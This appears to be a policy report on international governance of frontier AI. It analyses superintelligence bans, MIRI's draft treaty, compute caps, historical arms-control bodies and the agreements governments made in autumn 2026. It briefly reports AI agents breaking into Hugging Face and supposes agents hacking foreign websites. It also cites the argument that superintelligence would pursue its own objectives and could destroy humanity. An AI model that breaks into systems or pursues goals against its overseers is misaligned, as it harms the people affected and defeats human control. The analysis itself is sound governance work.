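- A permanent ban outlaws a kind of system and sets no test that would lift the ban.
- A conditional halt lasts until developers meet stated tests. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports it.
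- A cap on training compute forbids runs above a fixed number of operations, whatever the resulting model can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft.
- An agreed slowing, or "pacing", lets development continue at a lower speed.

A single bill can combine several of these measures. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police AI. The bill would also pause training above 10^25 operations until a federal safety review is in place, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Someone could reasonably support the pause but oppose the ban.

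Capping training computation or slowing its growth restrains AI less than it seems to, because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the best model under a fixed cap improves as if its developer had tripled the computation every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If laboratories agreed to double it each year instead of quadrupling it, combined growth from computation and better methods would fall from 12-fold to sixfold a year. A 144-fold gain would then take about 2.8 years instead of two, a delay of about nine months.

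### The MIRI draft, article by article

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the most detailed plan for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its drafters admitted that they were not well versed in international law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the 2025 agreement's limits.

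Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory develop it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the draft's limits without permission is trying to develop superintelligence. Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council does the daily work, and the head of that body can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

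Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer must disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

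The ceiling matches the one proposed for the Multinational AGI Consortium. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, members would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for breaking the ban. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production. Inspectors would monitor how declared chips are used, and owners would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors could not verify.

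The two-year figure assumes that training methods do not improve. After two years of progress at the rate assumed above, the same 16 chips could match that model in under three months. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Under Article IX, each member would set up an agency to enforce these restrictions at home. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

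Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the executive council. The system exists because these two governments don't trust each other, so the drafters should have copied that rule too.

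Article XI gives an accused state five days to explain itself, but the Council can find a violation only by consensus, so any Council member can block the finding. Article XII avoids this veto by letting any member act alone when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The member should normally try sanctions first, but it may go on to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but states outside the treaty are not bound by that promise. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would say that training a model is not an armed attack. A strike on the United States or China would also mean attacking a nuclear power.

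Under Article XIII, the technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need changing. Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years but leaves amendments to the Council. Article XV lets a member leave after 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that has just decided to race for more powerful AI would have little reason to comply. The paper acknowledges this problem, citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests stronger options such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

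The halt is meant to be conditional, ending when, for example, researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. But none of the agreement's 15 articles contains such a test. The agreement has no end date and changing it requires both founders' consent, so either one could keep the halt going forever.

The draft also controls training much more tightly than use. Its assessment in August 2025 was that running existing models would do little to advance dangerous research, and it warned that a later halt would need more intrusive controls. Agents that had already finished training broke into Hugging Face the following summer, so a treaty negotiated now would probably have to restrict some uses as well.

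### A prohibition without the details, and calls for pacing

In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI and a co-author of the plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, argued for prohibition in the online magazine Persuasion. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not specify a computation limit, a voting rule or a test for lifting the ban. He argues mainly that superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so no government could use it as a weapon, and none has an interest in building it or in anyone else doing so. He repeated the call that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

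Miotti draws hope from nuclear non-proliferation because nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is less encouraging than he suggests, because nine states own nuclear weapons and have not used them in war since then, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails the first time anyone builds one.

Dario Amodei and the other company heads who backed pacing in September 2026 asked for much less than a ban. António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech at the UN that month. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but thought they fell short. He wants every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

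Common testing standards and incident reports, which company heads requested at the Security Council, could start long before a treaty, but they would not stop any training run. An agreement on pace needs a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly increase in computation, or nobody can tell whether a laboratory has broken the agreement. The companies that profit from speed should not set that limit.

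### One weapons treaty that held and one that a founder broke

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. There have been serious breaches. Syria used sarin after joining in 2013, and Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. Still, members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that all of it had been destroyed.

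The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a breach but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

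Inspectors probably made much of the difference, but so did the nature of the weapons. Chemical arsenals fill warehouses, and by the 1990s most armies had little use for them, whereas a biological programme can be hidden in ordinary laboratories. A halt on AI would have to police both kinds of activity, since large data centres are about as conspicuous as chemical plants, while forbidden research needs only a few skilled people and common equipment. Pasechnik's defection is a good argument for the draft's offer of asylum, but he defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and violations of an AI treaty would have to be discovered sooner.

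### The argument for a halt

The case that MIRI and Miotti make rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence would endanger everyone, including whoever built it.
2. No developer or country can remove the danger by itself.
3. States can verify a halt.
4. A halt would cost less than the risk it removes.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody knows how large the risk is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10% is intolerable, because governments already impose strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This is a good reason to take precautions under uncertainty, but it will not persuade a leader who believes that superintelligence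 would obey its makers and so sees it as a prize rather than a common danger.

On the second premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. But a leading developer might remove the danger without stopping, by using its own AI systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Scher and colleagues answer that any system strong enough to solve that problem may already be too dangerous to trust. This shows that the plan is risky, but not that it must fail. Miotti replies more convincingly that even if one company found a solution, nothing would stop a careless rival from going ahead without it.

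The third premise is the most fragile because, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn, falling computing needs make verification harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can reach the paused frontier in less time. Suppose a hidden project would need 24 months at the start of a pause, its computing power doubles every year, and inspectors take nine months to find it. A project that started one year into the pause would need 12 months, so inspectors would catch it in time. One that started two years in would need six, and would finish before inspectors found it.

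In reply, Miotti wants governments to act before the resources needed for development become too small to detect, and MIRI's draft would slow the decline in those resources by capping chip production and restricting research. The cap could work while a few factories make nearly all the chips. Restrictions on research are much harder to check, yet a halt lasting decades would depend on them. *Agreements Have a Clock* is somewhat reassuring, because in its model matched safety research by both sides makes cheating less attractive.

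The fourth premise depends on how long the halt lasts and how much safer it makes the world. Suppose a halt permanently cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 400 million lives. If the AI it held back would have saved ten million lives a year, a halt shorter than 40 years would save more lives than it lost. If the halt cut the risk by only one point, the limit would be eight years. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer halt.

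MIRI's draft treaty would preserve some of AI's benefits by leaving existing models in use and permitting specialised work such as drug discovery. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk presenting the proposal, the speaker conceded that it would still require some sacrifices.

A halt would also entrench whoever is ahead when it begins. Companies that had already trained models above the ceiling could keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally train a rival. Every other country would need American and Chinese approval for its medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is far worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They may be right, but customers in countries such as Brazil would still be paying companies shielded from new competitors for ageing models. Negotiators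 could require those companies to license their models at regulated prices. This would make the halt easier for everyone else to accept, but it would give the companies a reason to oppose it.

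## Which forms states could create in time

A halt, a joint laboratory or an inspectorate helps only if governments can create it before the danger arrives. An institution for AI is feasible in this sense if it passes four tests:

- Enough of the states that its task requires would join.
- Somebody could check whether they were complying.
- It could start work in time.
- It would last as long as the danger does.

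An institution that fails one test cannot make up for it by doing well on another. A treaty that 150 states would sign next year could not restrain frontier training if the United States and China stayed out, and even a perfect inspection system would not help if it started too late. The tests also conflict, because governments are more willing to join when inspectors can see less.

### How long earlier bodies took to start

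The table shows how long each body took to begin work after an early official step towards creating it. The last column adds that time to 21 September 2026, when 22 leaders asked states to explore an AI institution.

| Body | First step | At work | Time taken | Same pace from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit decision, July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months | June 2027 |
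| International Energy Agency | American proposal, December 1973 | November 1974 | 11 months | August 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Advisory body's report, September 2024 | Members' terms began, February 2026 | 17 months | Already at work |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | American invitation to a conference, September 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 7 months | April 2029 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | May 2030 |
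| CERN | Louis de Broglie's proposal, December 1949 | September 1954 | 4 years 10 months | July 2031 |
| Chemical weapons organisation | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | 2043 |

The starting dates are debatable. For example, counting from the American draft treaty of 1984 would shorten the chemical weapons case by four years, but it would still be by far the slowest.

The institutions that states created quickly began work without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force through a summit communiqué, and it has never had a treaty. The founders of the International Energy Agency signed a treaty but applied it provisionally while they ratified it, and they put the agency inside the OECD, which already had offices and staff. Aviation officials set up a provisional organisation, which was working by June 1945, almost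 two years before the civil aviation convention took effect. The UN General Assembly created the AI panel by resolution.

The energy agency's founders were also few and wanted much the same thing, which helped them agree quickly on substantial commitments. There were sixteen, most of them oil importers that had just lived through the Arab embargo. Members had to hold enough oil to replace 60 days of imports, and to share supplies in an emergency. The founders did not need the agreement of the embargo's organisers, whereas a body to restrain frontier AI training would need the agreement of the countries doing the training.

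The former OECD official who wrote in IPS Journal offers a different explanation for the speed of the energy agency and the task force, which is that governments started with what a new body needed to do and did not wait for the perfect institutional fit. That is good advice, but the chemical weapons negotiators also knew what they needed, and they still had to wait until 1987 for the Soviet Union to accept short-notice inspections. They then took five years to finish the text and more than four to bring it into force. The official also points out that the quick bodies would be hard to copy. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same job, but few countries have an AI ministry, and the ministries that exist have no power to investigate companies.

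Rivals can move quickly once both want an agreement. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and it was working by the end of August. Arranging inspections took much longer, mostly because reaching agreement took six years. President Reagan proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, and the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. They then ratified the treaty and had inspectors visiting missile sites by July 1988, seven months after signing.

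An international body may open years before it does the job people want from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency made its first inspection in 1962, five years after its founding. The Financial Action Task Force first published a list of uncooperative countries in 2000, ten years after its first recommendations. Starting small can therefore produce an organisation quickly, but it often takes much longer for that organisation to become powerful. An AI inspectorate would be delayed further if it needed monitoring equipment that does not yet exist.

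### Founding times and forecasts of AI progress

Whether 2027 or 2031 is soon enough depends on when AI becomes dangerous, and forecasts of that differ by decades. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same year by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform society because people and organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools.

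*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the researchers who were asked about every occupation instead of every task gave a 50% date of 2116. Answers this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for a timetable, and the survey predates three years of rapid progress.

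Even so, the task-based figures give a rough idea of the odds. If the 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047 are spread evenly, at two points a year, the chance that such machines exist by 2030 is 16%. An organisation founded at the atomic agency's pace would therefore have an 84% chance of being ready in time, and one founded at the chemical weapons organisation's pace would have a 58% chance. Both figures are probably too high, because AI could become dangerous well before it outperforms people at everything. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, only bodies that already exist or could open during 2027 would help.

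Governments could open treaty negotiations in 2027 without settling on one forecast, and set up a provisional body in the meantime, as the aviation planners did. If the danger turns out to be decades away, they will have lost little by starting early. The main risk is that the treaty regulates the wrong thing, for instance by limiting training computation when small models have become the problem.

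### How long international bodies last

*Death of International Organizations* (Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that well over a third of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2015 had ceased to exist.

Many of the survivors do very little. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations and classed about 52% of them as alive and 10% as dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which remained somewhat active but made no progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to stay alive if they had some independence and were based in a city where good staff wanted to live. Many of Gray's cases were regional trade bodies, so an AI organisation might fare better or worse. Still, her study suggests that holding meetings is not enough to show that an institution is succeeding.

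Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) tested which features of an organisation's design help it to survive. In their sample of 150 organisations, the size of the permanent staff was the only feature that significantly reduced the risk of an organisation ending. Clauses that made a treaty more flexible had no effect. Governments may pay for large staffs at organisations they already value, so hiring more people would not necessarily save a weak one. But if large staffs do help organisations survive, the tests of time and durability conflict, because bodies that open within a year usually open small. The Financial Action Task Force met both tests with only a temporary mandate, which its members kept renewing for 30 years until they made it permanent in 2019.

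An agreement on restraint depends less on the organisation's survival than on whether the leading states stay in it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and withdrew in 2019. The current US government is more willing than most to leave international bodies. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from 66 of them, including the UN's climate science panel.

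### What governments signed and what they said

The best evidence of who would join an AI institution is what governments did in the autumn of 2026. They produced several texts and many speeches, and press reports often mix the two.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What kind of act | Who took part, and when counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signed statement | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September) |
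| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Each government published its own account | The United States and China |
| 29 September | White House accord | Signed, voluntary | President Trump and six companies (29 September) |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Signed, voluntary | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil-society bodies (9 November) |
| 23 November | Guterres's appeal in Barbados | Speech | None |
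| 25 November | UN draft resolution on AI governance | Committee vote | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |
| 1 December | EU ministers' call for a global agreement | Remarks | None |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the statement Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The statement sets no threshold or penalty, and because it sets no date, governments could explore the idea for years.

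The absence of major countries from the call's signatories matters more than its wording. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The signatories host too little of the world's computing power to restrain frontier training, even if they kept every promise. They could do more about standards, because they include Germany and the Netherlands, which have large markets or important suppliers, and Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, which extend the group beyond the West.

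**The US–China agreement.** *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts that the two governments published after their presidents met in September. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The announced terms do not limit what either country may build. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

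By 11 November the US-China AI dialogue existed but the channel was still being set up, according to a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. One likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results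 might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even so, the agreement is the only one of the autumn's texts that commits both leading states to anything. Three days before the agreement, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His government is evidently willing to make a narrow deal with Beijing but not a broad one at the UN.

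Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with the heads of six technology companies, which *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) names as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times) describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No foreign government is involved. However, outside auditors would get American developers used to having outsiders examine their safety work, which an international inspectorate would also require.

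The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and signatories as of 9 November. Six states had signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All but France had also signed the September call. Ten companies had signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list.

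The signatories promised more than they had in September. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country appears among the signatories of 9 November. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

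The declaration stayed open for signature. Two weeks later, President Macron said in a video message to the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before entering a market. That requirement would give the declaration the penalty it lacks. France could hardly impose it alone, since the European Union makes most rules for its single market, but American developers would find an EU-wide rule hard to ignore.

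**The Barbados appeal.** In his speech on 23 November, António Guterres urged states to develop an AI risk management framework "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit's own call asked them only to "begin discussions". Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the organisers wanted common principles that each country could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Gill, a UN official, explained that many countries would need help even with this, because low-income countries have six incident response teams, while rich countries have about 500.

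Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take the framework further. Money may be harder to obtain than agreement on principles. In September 2024, Guterres endorsed seven recommendations, including the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and a global fund (*Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue within a year, but Guterres was still proposing a fund in Barbados, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

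Votes on the UN's work on AI have become more divided, which at first sight suggests that support is collapsing. The General Assembly set up its AI panel by consensus in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). On 25 November, an Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 (Rowan, 2026, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*).

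The last vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia introduced the draft. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the text tried to influence another UN process before proper discussions had begun. Governments that voted against the draft could still support the panel. But the draft divided members even though it would bind nobody, and a treaty with binding duties would give them much more to argue about. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

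UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, relaying a Politico report, quotes Hungary's technology minister as saying that the EU should initiate an international agreement. French and Estonian ministers spoke more generally about Europe's role and shared understanding of the risks. As of 1 December, the EU had not adopted a negotiating position in response, so the proposal had ministers' support but no mandate.

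The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support before the Global Dialogue's next session in May 2027. Informal plenaries are for exchanging views and do not adopt resolutions, so the Assembly would need to pass a resolution at a formal session to start negotiations on the framework convention that Singapore proposed. Singapore's foreign minister suggested beginning with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. The Paris signatories began with the same measures.

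The G20 may offer a quicker route, because a communiqué could set up a standards group without a treaty, much as the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain will chair it in 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement that year, according to Stanciuc. But the G20 works by consensus, so the American government could block a standards group.

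### The forms compared

The scores below are judgements, as of early December 2026, about whether states could create each form and keep it going. They do not measure how much good each form would do. A verified limit on training, for example, scores badly but would do far more to slow a race than a scientific panel, which scores well partly because it requires so little of states. Adding the scores across a row would be misleading, because one "poor" can be enough to make a proposal fail.

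| Form | Enough members | Checking | In time | Lasting | Fact that would change the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Good: nearly all states take part, despite American objections | Good: members have almost no duties to check | Good: both already exist | Fair: governments review them in 2027 | The Assembly declines to renew them |
| US–China incident channel | Good: both governments have agreed to it | Fair: either could hide an incident | Good: it needs staff and a threshold, but no treaty | Fair: it depends on both answering in a crisis | One side conceals a serious incident, or both pass laws that make companies report |
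| Shared tests and incident formats | Good: a few willing states can start | Fair: testers depend on developers for access | Good: testing institutes exist and the Paris signatories have begun | Fair: companies can withdraw cooperation | The United States makes access for evaluators a legal duty |
| Peer-reviewed standards without a treaty | Fair: about 20 governments look willing, but neither leading state does | Good: reviewers can examine laws and regulators | Good: the money-laundering body took nine months | Good: that body has lasted since 1989 | The G20 endorses such a group in 2027 |
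| Treaty agency that certifies countries | Fair: it needs a large market behind it | Fair: members must trust one another's regulators | Fair: similar agencies took about two and a half to four years | Good: the aviation and atomic agencies have survived for decades | The EU makes certification a condition of market access |
| US–China inspectorate for large training runs | Poor: neither government has agreed to any limit | Fair: inspectors could count chips at large sites, but better tools are unfinished | Fair: inspectors could start within months of a deal, which might take years | Poor: either state could leave, and training needs fewer chips over time | Both presidents publicly accept a verified limit |
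| Joint safety laboratory | Fair: middle powers could pay for it, but it needs companies' models | Good: members can see the payments and the published results | Fair: CERN took almost five years, though a provisional body began in 1952 | Good: CERN has run for more than 70 years | A leading developer agrees to lend its models |
| Joint project to build advanced AI | Poor: leading companies and China have strong reasons to refuse | Poor: members would have to find every rival project | Poor: it must overtake or absorb firms that are already ahead | Poor: the largest member could take it over | The United States offers to share control as well as profits |
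| Worldwide halt | Poor: Washington rejects it, and every country near the frontier must join | Fair at first, then poor as training needs fewer chips | Poor: it needs the inspectorate and much wider consent | Poor: one departure could restart the race | A severe accident persuades both leading states, and inspectors learn to find small sites |
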